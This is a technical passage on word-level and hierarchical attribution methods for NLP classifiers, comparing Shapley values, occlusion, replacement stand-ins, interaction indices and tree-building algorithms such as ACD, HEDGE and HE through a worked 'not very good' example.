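The Shapley value of word $j$ is its average effect over all the orders $\pi$ in which one could add the $n$ words to an empty text:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(Q_j^{\pi} \cup \{j\}) - v(Q_j^{\pi})\big]$$

where $Q_j^{\pi}$ is the set of words that come before $j$ in the order $\pi$.

Three words can be ordered in six ways. "Good" comes first in two of them and adds 2.0 each time. It comes last in two and adds −0.4 each time. In the other two, it adds −1.0 when it follows only "not" and 2.8 when it follows only "very". The six changes sum to 5.0, so the Shapley value of "good" is 5.0/6, or about 0.83.

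| Score | not | very | good | very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Occlusion | −4.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Equal average over contexts | −2.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | −2.22 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.22 |

Since the three Shapley values add up to the margin of −1.0, each one is a word's share of this prediction. In the example with "superb" and "wonderful", each word gets 1.5.

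The last column scores "very good" additively, by summing its words' Shapley values. Another method treats "very good" as a single unit that either joins "not" or doesn't. The phrase's score is then the average of 3.0 and −0.5, which is 1.25. The two results are close here but can differ more in other cases. Only the second method can reflect an interaction between "very" and "good" without first dividing it between the two words.

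The equal average and the Shapley value are also close, because they average the same four effects with slightly different weights. The weights differ much more in longer texts. With 20 words, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/20 to the case where a word is added to an empty text. An equal average over all contexts gives that case a weight of 1/524,288, and nearly all of its weight goes to contexts with about half the words missing.

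An exact calculation for 20 words needs the model's output for 1,048,576 versions of the text, so people usually sample orders at random instead. A hundred orders would take about 2,000 runs, but Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on PE that such estimates can converge slowly.

### PE's shortcut

PE avoids the sampling by replacing the Shapley value with one leave-one-out difference:

$$\tilde\phi_j = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{j\})$$

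where $N$ is the set of all words. Chen and colleagues argue that attention doesn't depend on word order, that position codes depend only on the position, and that language-model training teaches a network to fill in blanks. From this they assume that the larger sets of words already include the contributions from the smaller ones, so that going through the combinations is unnecessary.

The argument about word order doesn't support the shortcut. The orders in the Shapley formula determine which words are present when $j$ is added, but $v$ takes only a set of words, so its value never depended on their order of addition. The computation is long because there are many different sets to evaluate, and attention's insensitivity to order doesn't reduce their number. The model's ability to fill in blanks could make a word's effect more stable across contexts, but how stable it is has to be measured.

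In the running example, a word's effect depends on which other words are present. "Not" changes the margin by −0.5 alone, −0.8 next to "very", −3.5 next to "good" and −4.0 next to both. Its Shapley value is −2.22, but the shortcut uses only the last figure, −4.0. For "good", the shortcut gives the wrong sign, with a score of −0.4 where the Shapley value is 0.83.

PE uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the margin, but the sign still reverses. The Shapley value of "good" is about −13 percentage points, meaning that the word counts against the negative prediction, whereas the shortcut gives about +9 points.

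The shortcut is exact if every word has the same effect in every context. In that case, words don't interact, and a tree would add no information to the scores of single words.

Chen and colleagues support the leave-one-out shortcut with an ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of a method. PE's word score combines the leave-one-out difference with two distances that reflect meaning and syntax. Without the leave-one-out part, PE does worse at finding words whose removal lowers the predicted probability. But leave-one-out selects words for that property, so this result was likely whether or not the leave-one-out difference resembles a Shapley value. The ablation also compares the shortcut only with omitting the term, not with using a Shapley value. A direct test would compute both values on reviews short enough for the exact Shapley value to be feasible, and report how often their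 signs disagree.

### What the model receives in place of a missing word

The table of $v$ lists a margin of −1.5 for "not good" but doesn't show what the model received in place of "very". A different replacement can change every number in the table, and therefore all four scores.

| Stand-in | Input when "very" is missing | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not good" | The text gets shorter and later words move forward |
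| Padding | "not", a filler symbol, "good" | The filler appears where the model doesn't expect it |
| Mask token | "not", a mask symbol, "good" | The symbol is familiar from pretraining but usually not from the task |
| Attention mask | "not", a hidden position, "good" | The other words take over the hidden word's attention weight |
| Sampled words | "not so good", "not that good" and so on | The new words bring in their own meaning |

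The attention mask, available only in transformers, leaves the word in the text but stops every other position from attending to it. If an attention head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on "good", "not" and "very", hiding "good" raises the weights on "not" and "very" to 0.75 and 0.25. Jin and colleagues implement Direct Feed for BERT by hiding everything except the phrase and the special token used for classification.

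*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes the same operation for current language models and uses it to test attribution scores. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive variant on written reasoning steps. This variant sets the attention to one earlier step to zero and rescales the rest, but it does not remove the traces that step has already left in later steps, so its scores can miss influence that travels through the text in between.

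### When the altered text is unlike the training data

A classifier learns from natural sentences, and a sentence with a word removed may fall outside the training distribution, the range of texts that the training data represent. The output can then change because the input is unusual, in addition to any change caused by the loss of the word itself.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, describe a model that is 97.9% confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun." is positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%. The log-odds margin falls from 3.8 to 2.1, although the change in probability looks modest. Replacing the comma with the word "a" leaves the confidence at 97.7%, so the padding token seems to cause most of the drop.

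A constant bias of this kind affects the four scores differently. Suppose padding lowers the margin of every altered version of "not very good" by 0.6, however many words are missing. The isolated score of "good" drops from 2.0 to 1.4. Its occlusion score rises from −0.4 to 0.2, so the word looks mildly favourable only because of the padding. Its Shapley value rises only from 0.83 to 1.03, because it mostly compares one altered text with another, and the bias cancels in those comparisons.

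SOC gets little of this protection. Its sampled contexts are meant to read naturally, so each comparison is between a fairly normal text and a padded one, and the score includes the full 0.6. Kim and colleagues object to SOC because it samples the context but still pads the phrase.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to scores computed from changed text because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. When the changed text is unlike any training input, the output also depends on the random starting weights and on design choices made before training. The usual objection is that one can't tell whether the strange input or the lost information caused the output to change. Hase et al. find this too weak because, for one trained model, replacing the words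 clearly caused the change.

They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a single mask token, an input that never occurred in the training data. Two training runs might give that input margins of 0 and 1.5. If both models give "good" a margin of 2.0, its occlusion score is 2.0 in one and 0.5 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

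To compare stand-ins, Hase and colleagues trained ten models of BERT and ten of the closely related RoBERTa on each of two tasks, SST-2 and SNLI, the latter of which involves classifying how two sentences relate. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They reasoned that a stand-in that preserves more accuracy makes the input less unusual for the model. The attention mask and the mask token preserved the most accuracy. For BERT on SST-2, setting the word's vector to zero was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. Averaging over words generated by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best stand-in.

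The result for sampled words is surprising because they are supposed to keep the text natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of strangeness, because a fluent replacement can carry sentiment of its own and change the prediction. The language model also has little context for choosing words when 80% of the tokens are missing. The experiment is good evidence against sampled words when large parts of the text are missing, as they often are for isolated scores and for the smaller sets in a Shapley calculation. It is weaker evidence against sampling a replacement for one word in an otherwise intact review.

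### Filling the gap with plausible words

Kim and colleagues favour sampled words for that smaller task. For each missing token, BERT's language model supplies the probability of every candidate, and the method averages the classifier's output over them:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde x_i} p(y \mid \tilde x_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the method keeps only candidate replacements to which BERT gives a probability above 0.00001. It averages the classifier's predictions over these candidates, weighted by their probability. The original token's score is the log odds of the actual prediction minus the log odds of this average.

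On SST-2, words that people had labelled as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. This shows that the choice of replacement changes the scores a good deal, but it is weaker evidence that the lower scores are more faithful, because a classifier may respond to words that people consider neutral. Kim and colleagues also report that replacing the top-scored words lowers the prediction faster with their method, but the replacements in that test come from the same language model used to compute the scores.

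The method extends to phrases by filling in one token after another, so the number of combinations multiplies with each token. Ten candidates for each of five tokens make 100,000 texts for one phrase. This makes SOC's choice to sample the neighbours and pad the phrase look more reasonable, though the padding remains a weakness.

Sampling replacement words also changes what the score means. If the language model is 90% sure that the missing word is the original one, the original prediction gets 90% of the weight in the average, so the word gets a low score however much the classifier relies on it. For "not very good", the candidates for the last word might include "bad" as well as "good". The score then compares "good" with its likely alternatives, while occlusion is supposed to compare it with its absence.

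A more recent method, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), keeps LIME's linear model but uses a large language model to replace words with fluent text instead of deleting them. For each text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 versions, half meant to keep the predicted class and half meant to push the prediction towards another one. Mihaila and colleagues compared the word rankings with the words people had marked as important in 150 texts that BERT models had classified correctly. On the measure they used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

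| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Hate speech (HateXplain) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP, with deletion | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM, with infilling | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

They attribute LIME's poor results to broken texts such as "movie bad". The middle row makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also deletes words, yet on the grammar task it comes close to LIME-LLM and far above LIME.

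The infilling also introduces a confound. The versions of the text meant to change the prediction preferentially replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and a language model chooses replacements to fit a target class. The language model's associations between words and sentiment can therefore affect the explanation, and they would probably match people's associations even if the classifier relied on something else. The results are evidence that the explanations are more plausible, but they don't show whether the explanations are faithful to the classifier.

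### The same problem in current language models

Research on newer models hasn't settled on a neutral replacement for removed words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and assumes this removes their meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a narrower claim about the diffusion language model it uses. That model learns to restore masked words at every position, so the mask token comes to represent missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, don't get this training, and the paper regards padding tokens and zero vectors as unfamiliar inputs for them.

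A mask token can represent a missing word if the model has learned to treat it that way. Calling some other token a mask doesn't have that effect. BERT is an intermediate case because its pretraining includes mask tokens, but fine-tuning it as an ordinary sentiment classifier does not. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison for that reason. However, it was one of the two best replacements in tests by Hase and colleagues, so what BERT learns in pretraining apparently carries over to some extent.

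*Noiser* (2025) adds small, bounded noise to a word's vector instead of removing the word, and scores the word by how well the prediction withstands the noise. It argues that even minor substitutions can push a text out of distribution. Adding noise keeps the input closer to normal, but it measures how sensitive the prediction is to a slight change in the word's vector, not the effect of the word's presence. For papers that do remove tokens, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing results only under identical alterations.

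### Changing the model or correcting its outputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on altered texts from the start. In counterfactual training, each training example appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered SNLI texts and almost erased the differences between the stand-ins they tried for removed tokens. It lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

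This is probably the most convincing remedy for someone who is about to train a classifier. It doesn't help explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. Keeping the original label after removing words also causes some trouble with negation. If random removal turns "not very good" into "very good", the training example still has the label "negative", which wrongly teaches the model that "very good" is negative. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the remedy removes all influence of the random seed.

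Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model itself. They measure what they call missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact and on altered inputs. A model that splits its predictions evenly between positive and negative on intact texts but labels 70% of the altered ones negative would have a bias of 0.08 on their scale, where 0 means no shift. Their tests include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, with a made-up string replacing the missing words.

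This measure also picks up some real effects. Randomly removing words from negative reviews sometimes removes a "not" and makes the text favourable, and a good classifier should then change its prediction. If positive reviews depend less on single words, the balance of predicted classes shifts even if the model is not at fault.

The correction, MCal, applies a linear map $R(z) = Wz + b$ to the logits $z$ of an altered input, with $W$ and $b$ chosen so that the result matches the model's prediction for the intact input. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each proportion of missing words, since the bias tends to grow with that proportion. They report that MCal often reduces the bias more than retraining does, while replacement methods, such as deleting the words in text, give inconsistent results. A linear map can remove a constant bias like the 0.6 in the example above,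 so MCal is an attractive option when retraining isn't possible.

But their main test of explanation quality uses brain scans, so it is unclear how much the correction improves scores for words. The way they fit the map is also a concern, because the target for "not very good" is still the negative class after "not" is removed. Occlusion is supposed to measure the resulting change to a positive prediction. A single linear map can't undo every such change, but it may shrink real effects along with spurious ones.

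## Measuring the interaction between two groups

Separate scores for word groups are not enough to determine which groups a tree-building algorithm should join. In "not very good", the words "very" and "good" score 0.2 and 2.0 in isolation, and the phrase "very good" scores 3.0. The algorithm needs a measure of how much of the 3.0 comes from combining the two words. Most methods use some version of the second difference, but they differ in which other words are present when they measure it.

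### The second difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be two groups and let $S$ be the set of other words that are present. The second difference is

$$\Delta_{AB}(S) = v(S\cup A\cup B) - v(S\cup A) - v(S\cup B) + v(S)$$

When no other words are present, the interaction between A and B is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither). The last term is needed because v(A) and v(B) both include the model's default output, so subtracting them removes it twice.

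For "very" and "good", the second difference is 3.0 − 0.2 − 2.0 + 0 = 0.8. This is the difference between the 1.0 that "very" adds to "good" and the 0.2 it adds to an empty text. If "not" is also present, the second difference is −1.0 + 0.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.6. So the strength of an interaction depends on its context, just as the effect of a single word does.

| | not, very | very, good | not, good |
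|---|---|---|---|
| Third word absent | −0.3 | 0.8 | −3.0 |
| Third word present | −0.5 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Average of the two | −0.4 | 0.7 | −3.1 |

A negative second difference can mean that two words repeat each other or that one reverses the other. In the earlier example, "superb" and "wonderful" repeat each other. The margin is 3.0 whether one or both are present, so their second difference is 3.0 − 3.0 − 3.0 + 0 = −3.0. "Not" and "good" also get −3.0, but because "not" reverses "good". To tell the two cases apart, we need the four values of $v$ as well as the second difference.

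The measured interaction also depends on the output scale. Suppose two words each add 2.0 to the margin and don't interact on that scale. If the probability of the positive class starts at 50%, one word raises it to 88% and both raise it to 98%. The second difference of the probabilities is then −28 percentage points, only because probabilities can't go above 100%. HEDGE computes its interaction scores from probabilities, so they include some of this effect. In the running example, adding "not" to the context reduces the very/good interaction from 0.8 to 0.6 on the margin, but raises it from 2 to 11 percentage points on the probability of the positive class.

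### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over contexts, much as the Shapley value averages a single word's effect. With $n$ groups in total, including $A$ and $B$, it is

$$I_{AB} = \sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{AB}(S)$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other groups. Every size of $S$ gets the same total weight. With three words there are only two contexts for each pair, each with a weight of one half, so the last row of the table gives the index: −0.4, 0.7 and −3.1.

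Chen and colleagues use this index in HEDGE to decide where to split a span. They treat the two parts of a possible split as $A$ and $B$, and the other spans in the current division of the text as the context. At the first split there are no other spans, so the index is a plain second difference. For "not" and "very good", the index on the margin is −1.0 + 0.5 − 3.0 + 0 = −3.5. This value combines the effects of "not" on "very", on "good" and on the two together.

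The number of contexts grows quickly as the text is split into more spans. With 20 spans, the 18 that aren't being compared can be present or absent in 262,144 ways. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only $m$ neighbouring spans and set $m$ to 2 in their experiments. With one neighbour on each side, there are four contexts. The context with neither neighbour and the one with both each get a weight of 1/3, and the two with a single neighbour each get 1/6. Scoring one possible split then takes 16 runs of the classifier.

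They justify this by assuming that a word or phrase usually interacts strongly with its neighbours. But the shortcut requires a somewhat different assumption: that distant words have little effect on the interaction between $A$ and $B$. For example, even if "not" and "good" interact strongly in every review, a phrase three lines earlier, such as "my friends all said it was", could change how much that interaction matters.

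The formula also treats every word outside $S$ as missing, so HEDGE pads the distant words. In a long review, the classifier receives mostly padding. Leaving the distant words in place would take the same number of runs and keep the input closer to a normal text, but the score would describe the interaction in that particular review.

Chen and colleagues report that $m = 2$ performs well and that a larger $m$ can improve the results further. This suggests that the nearest spans provide much, but not all, of the useful context. The assumption looks weaker for tasks that compare two sentences. In an example Ju and colleagues give from one such task, the key combination is "has a" and "available", which are far apart in the input.

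### Asking how one group changes the other's score

HE measures an interaction through whatever attribution method the user has chosen. It scores one group, removes the other group, scores the first again and records the change. It then does the same with the groups swapped. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, define the measure as

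$$\phi_{ij} = \big|a(g_i) - a^{-g_j}(g_i)\big| + \big|a(g_j) - a^{-g_i}(g_j)\big|$$

where $a(g_i)$ is the attribution score of group $g_i$ and $a^{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score with $g_j$ removed.

The preprint version of the paper proves that this measure is closely related to the second difference when $a$ is leave-one-out. Let $X$ be the full text. The score of $g_i$ is $v(X) - v(X\setminus g_i)$, and after the removal of $g_j$ it is $v(X\setminus g_j) - v(X\setminus(g_i\cup g_j))$. Subtracting gives

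$$v(X) - v(X\setminus g_i) - v(X\setminus g_j) + v(X\setminus(g_i\cup g_j))$$

This is the second difference with all the other words present. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change it, so the two terms of HE's measure are equal and their sum is twice the absolute second difference. The factor of two doesn't affect which pair has the strongest interaction.

The table of $v$ shows the same thing. "Good" has a leave-one-out score of −0.4 in "not very good" and 2.8 in "very good", so "not" changes its score by −3.2. "Not" scores −4.0 in the full phrase and −0.8 in "not very", so "good" changes its score by −3.2 too. On the margin, HE's measure is therefore 6.4 for "not" and "good", 1.2 for "very" and "good", and 1.0 for "not" and "very".

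HEDGE's interaction score is an average over contexts, and the proof by Ju and colleagues covers only the context in which every other word is present. They say the proof shows that HEDGE's score is a special case of their own, apart from the absolute value, but the formula they attribute to HEDGE leaves out the average.

The two methods differ in whether they take the absolute value. Ju and colleagues object that without it, a method ignores interactions in which groups reduce each other's attributions. With the absolute value, "superb" and "wonderful" count as strongly interacting because each makes the other unnecessary. Whether a tree should join such words depends on what the reader wants to learn. Joining them shows that the prediction can rely on either word, but a reader who sees only the size of the measure could conclude that the words strengthen each other.

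HE can also use LIME. To remove a group, Ju and colleagues refit LIME's linear model on only the altered versions of the text that lack the group. They sample 2,000 versions per text and reuse them, because new samples would add noise to the comparison. Each refit uses about half of them.

Unlike the leave-one-out version, this one averages over contexts. Suppose LIME weighted all eight versions of "not very good" equally. The coefficient of "good" would be its average effect, 0.85. With only the four versions without "not", it would be 2.4, a change of 1.55. The coefficient of "not" would change by the same amount without "good", from −2.2 to −0.65. The two changes add up to 3.1, the size of the Shapley interaction index for this pair. In longer texts, the total and the index would differ, because the index weights contexts differently and LIME gives more weight to versions close to the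 original. Changing the attribution method changes which contexts count. Ju and colleagues consider it reasonable that different attribution methods can lead to different trees, since the meaning of the scores also differs.

Some methods that use gradients apply the same idea. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) describe Integrated Hessians, which applies the attribution method Integrated Gradients to its own results. They interpret the outcome as one feature's contribution to another feature's contribution. Integrated Hessians sums second derivatives, the smooth counterpart of second differences, along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

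### ACD's joining score

ACD enlarges a group by one adjacent word at a time. Singh and colleagues rank the possible additions by what they call the CD interaction score, which they define as the score of the enlarged group minus the score of the original group. If the isolated scores from the table stand in for CD scores, adding "very" to "good" gives 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. The second difference is 0.8 because it also subtracts the 0.2 that "very" scores on its own, which does not depend on "good".

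In general, for a group $A$, an added word $w$ and group scores $\phi$, the joining score is

$$\phi(A\cup w) - \phi(A) = \Delta_{Aw} + \big[\phi(w) - \phi(\varnothing)\big]$$

The part in brackets can be much larger than the interaction. Adding "good" to "very" scores 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8, although it produces the same phrase as adding "very" to "good". In a classifier that only adds up word weights, all second differences are zero, but each word's joining score equals its weight. ACD would then favour adding the adjacent words with the highest weights, and a reader could mistake the resulting groups for phrases the model had learned.

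The score as printed is defensible because Singh and colleagues want to find predictive groups, and adding a strong word does make a group more predictive. But then the tree can't show which words interact. Subtracting the added word's own score would correct this with little extra computation, because ACD already scores every single word at the start. The software that Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019) released lets users change the type of interpretation in its settings, so comparing ACD trees requires checking which settings produced them.

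Other measures that researchers call interactions also include the words' own effects. Group ablation, one of the methods that Jumelet and Zuidema test, is the occlusion score of the pair, which is −0.5 for "very good". Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds pairs whose joint effect is not additive and combines them into sets. It then scores each set by keeping only its words and subtracting the output for a neutral input, which gives "very good" a score of 3.0. Including the words' own effects is less of a problem for Archipelago than for ACD, because Archipelago groups the words before scoring them, but the 3.0 is still a poor measure of how strongly they interact.

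### Which word changes which

People normally say that "not" modifies "good", not the reverse. The second difference can't represent this direction, because swapping the two groups doesn't change it. ACD's joining score depends on the order, but only because it includes the effect of the added word.

HE's measure contains two terms, one for each group's effect on the other. These terms are always equal with leave-one-out. They can differ with other attribution methods, but HE adds them, so the result doesn't show which effect is larger.

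One can recover some of the direction by reporting each word's effect with and without the other word, not only the change between the two. The table below averages these effects over the presence and absence of "very".

| Effect on the margin | Other word absent | Other word present | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", with or without "not" | 2.4 | −0.7 | −3.1 |
| "not", with or without "good" | −0.65 | −3.75 | −3.1 |

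Both effects change by −3.1, but the effect of "good" changes sign while the effect of "not" becomes more negative. This fits the usual description of "not" as the word that reverses the other, but it is still an interpretation of the outputs. Finding out whether the network computes "good" first and then applies "not" to it would require looking at the network's activations.

### When three words matter only together

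Suppose a classifier gives the phrase "phoned it in", which describes a lazy performance, a margin of −3.0 but gives every smaller set of its words a margin of 0. Then the second difference between "phoned" and "it" is 0 without "in" and −3.0 with "in". For every pair of words, the Shapley interaction index is −1.5 and HE's measure with leave-one-out is 6.0. A method that measures interactions with no other words present detects no interaction.

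None of these results shows that the words matter only as a set of three. An index of −1.5 for every pair could also come from a classifier in which each pair adds −1.5 to the margin and nothing else in the phrase has an effect. That classifier would give the whole phrase a margin of −4.5 instead of −3.0.

Separating the two cases requires measuring the three-way interaction, which is the amount by which a pair's second difference changes when the third word appears. In "not very good" it is −0.2, since the value for "not" and "good" goes from −3.0 to −3.2. The other two pairs change by the same amount. The margin of −1.0 is the sum of the single-word scores (1.7 in total), the pair interactions without the third word (−2.5 in total), and the three-way interaction (−0.2).

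The Shapley interaction index assigns half of the three-way interaction to each of the three pairs, so −0.2 becomes −0.3 in total. Adding the index for all pairs to the single-word scores therefore gives −1.1 instead of the prediction, −1.0. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Jumelet and Zuidema describe as an extension with additional theoretical properties, avoids this. When limited to single words and pairs, it assigns a third of the three-way interaction to each pair. The pairs then score about −0.37, 0.73 and −3.07, and all the scores add up to −1.0. The three-way interaction is still included in the pair scores and has no score of its own.

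Faith-Shap, another extension of the Shapley value, scores interactions within groups of words up to a chosen size, but the number of groups can be very large. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words. *SPEX* reports that existing interaction indices become infeasible to compute even for fairly small inputs because they consider every group.

Pairwise interactions may be enough for short reviews. *SPEX* compares methods on inputs with 32 to 63 features by removing the features each method ranks as most influential and measuring how much the output changes. On sentiment classification, methods limited to pairs did about as well as SPEX, which can find larger interactions. On two question-answering tasks, SPEX did better than all the other methods. This is only indirect evidence, since a method can choose the right words to remove without describing their interactions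 correctly.

### Do large interactions contain smaller ones?

Methods that join two groups at a time rely on interactions among three or more groups also showing up in pairs. At each step, they join the available pair with the strongest interaction, and they don't undo earlier joins. If three words interact but none of their pairs has a strong interaction, the algorithm will probably join each word to something else first.

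Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, tested a related property. Like SPEX, they describe the classifier's behaviour with Fourier coefficients, one for each set $T$ of words:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the second difference averaged equally over all contexts. "Not" and "good" have a coefficient of −3.1/4, or about −0.78. SPEX looks for the few large coefficients without calculating all of them. It chooses masked texts using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so that it can identify from the outputs which sets of words matter.

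Butler and colleagues took the $k$ largest coefficients and checked, for each set, what fraction of the sets formed by removing one word were also on the list. They call the average the direct subset rate. In "not very good", the five largest coefficients belong to the empty set, the three single words and the pair "not" and "good". Removing one word from any of these sets gives another set on the list, so the rate is 100%. For 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was consistently above 80%.

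That figure is weaker evidence for nesting than it looks. The empty set counts as a full success by definition, and every one-word set also counts as a full success if the empty set is on the list. A list of the empty set, 79 one-word sets and 20 pairs would have a rate of 80% even if none of the pairs contained any of the 79 words. Butler and colleagues also use two other measures of nesting, so their argument doesn't depend on this rate alone.

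The rate also depends on which coefficients are used. In the "phoned it in" example, all eight coefficients have the same size, 0.375, so the rate is 100% even though no smaller group has any effect by itself. This happens because each coefficient averages over contexts, including the one that completes the phrase. A high rate may therefore support joining groups by an averaged measure, such as the Shapley interaction index, but it doesn't support joining them by second differences taken with no other words present.

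ProxySPEX uses the nesting to run the model fewer times. It masks random sets of words, records the outputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. Their sentiment test ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews of 256 to 512 words.

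Decision trees learn nested interactions easily, and the accuracy test used new masked texts, so this result is better evidence that such interactions are common. But those texts were masked at random, with about half the words missing. The interactions that matter in them may differ from the ones that matter in the intact review.

Double negation shows how nesting can fail. *SPEX* uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which masking "never" turns a positive score negative. Suppose the margin is 2 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −2 when only one is present. Each word then has an average effect of zero, but their second difference is 8. A decision tree that splits on one word at a time gains nothing from splitting on either word first, so ProxySPEX could miss the pair. HE would find it because it tests pairs directly.

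An averaged pair measure can also miss the interaction when there is a third reversal. In "never fails to disappoint", suppose the margin is −2 when exactly one or all three of "never", "fails" and "disappoint" are present, and 2 otherwise. The second difference between "never" and "fails" is 8 without "disappoint" and −8 with it, so the Shapley interaction index is zero, and the same holds for the other two pairs. HE with leave-one-out would still detect a strong interaction, because it measures each pair only with the rest of the sentence present.

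## Building the tree from the model's behaviour

The tree-building algorithms use group scores or interactions to choose one join or one cut at a time. None of them searches all possible trees, because even short reviews have too many. ACD, HEDGE and HE use different rules to choose, and together they can produce all three possible trees for "not very good" from the same table of $v$. PE also uses linguistic information that doesn't come from the classifier's outputs.

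### ACD: growing a group word by word

ACD scores each word individually and queues the words from highest score to lowest. At each step it moves the top of the queue into the tree and extends each group it has just moved by one adjacent word. The enlarged group enters the queue with its joining score, which is its own score minus the score of the group it came from. Groups close enough to the top move in the same step, so several phrases can grow at once in a long review. A setting that Singh and colleagues fix at 90 for text controls how close they must be.

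We can run this procedure on "not very good", using $v$ in place of the decomposition scores. For the positive class, "good" is selected first, with a score of 2.0. Its only neighbour is "very", so "very good" enters the queue with a score of 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, which puts it at the top. The group grows from "good" to "very good" to "not very good", the same order as in the illustration by Singh and colleagues.

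This run follows only the group that starts from the top word. The words "very" and "not" are still in the queue, and the procedure as printed doesn't exclude a second group, "not very", that overlaps with "very good".

For the negative class, all the scores change sign. "Not" now comes first, with 0.5. "Not very" scores 0.6, so it enters the queue with 0.1, ahead of "very" at −0.2 and "good" at −2.0. The group grows from "not" to "not very" to "not very good".

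Singh and colleagues note that ACD's hierarchies are specific to a class. In this example, the model predicts the negative class, but explaining that class gives a less readable tree, in which "good" appears to make a mildly negative phrase more negative. The tree in which "not" reverses "very good" comes from explaining the positive class, which the model did not predict.

### HEDGE: cutting at the weakest interaction

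HEDGE starts with the whole text as one span. At each step it considers every gap between two words inside every current span, and measures the interaction between the part of the span to the left of the gap and the part to the right. It then cuts at the gap with the lowest value:

$$\min_{s}\ \min_{j}\ \phi(s_{\text{left of } j},\, s_{\text{right of } j})$$

where $s$ runs over the current spans and $j$ over the gaps in each. After 19 cuts, a 20-word text consists of single words, and HEDGE has scored every span that appeared along the way.

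"Not very good" can be split at two gaps. HEDGE explains the predicted class, which is negative, so the interactions have the opposite sign from those computed on $v$. The interaction between "not" and "very good" is 3.5, and the one between "not very" and "good" is 2.4. HEDGE cuts at the weaker interaction, so it first splits off "good" and then separates "not" from "very". HEDGE uses the probability scale, where the values are 56 and 47 percentage points, so the cut is the same.

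For the positive class, the two interaction values are −3.5 and −2.4. The algorithm cuts at the lower value, −3.5, which separates "not" from "very good". This is the stronger interaction, because it is larger in magnitude. Chen and colleagues describe HEDGE as detecting the weakest interactions, but the formula does this only when the interactions are positive. When they are negative, it cuts at the strongest one.

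This can also happen when HEDGE explains the predicted class, which is its normal use. In the earlier example of a favourable review, "superb" and "wonderful" each make the other unnecessary and have a second difference of −3.0. If they are next to each other, HEDGE would tend to separate them early, as if they interacted only weakly.

### HE: joining the strongest pair

HE starts from single words, measures the interaction between every pair of groups, and joins the pair with the highest value. It repeats this until one group contains the whole text. The groups it joins don't have to be adjacent. Because the measure takes absolute values, it doesn't matter which of two classes is being explained.

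With leave-one-out as the attribution method, HE's interaction is 6.4 for "not" and "good", 1.2 for "very" and "good", and 1.0 for "not" and "very". So HE joins "not" and "good" first, then adds "very". If we allowed only adjacent groups, it would join "very" and "good" first.

A tree is hard to draw above the sentence when its groups contain non-adjacent words. Ju and colleagues print one row per join, showing only the new group and its score. One example in their preprint is the review "A beguiling splash of pastel colors and prankish comedy from Disney". HE first joins "beguiling" and "comedy", then adds "splash", then "prankish", and continues one word at a time until every word is included. The tree is therefore a chain, and no second phrase forms elsewhere in the sentence.

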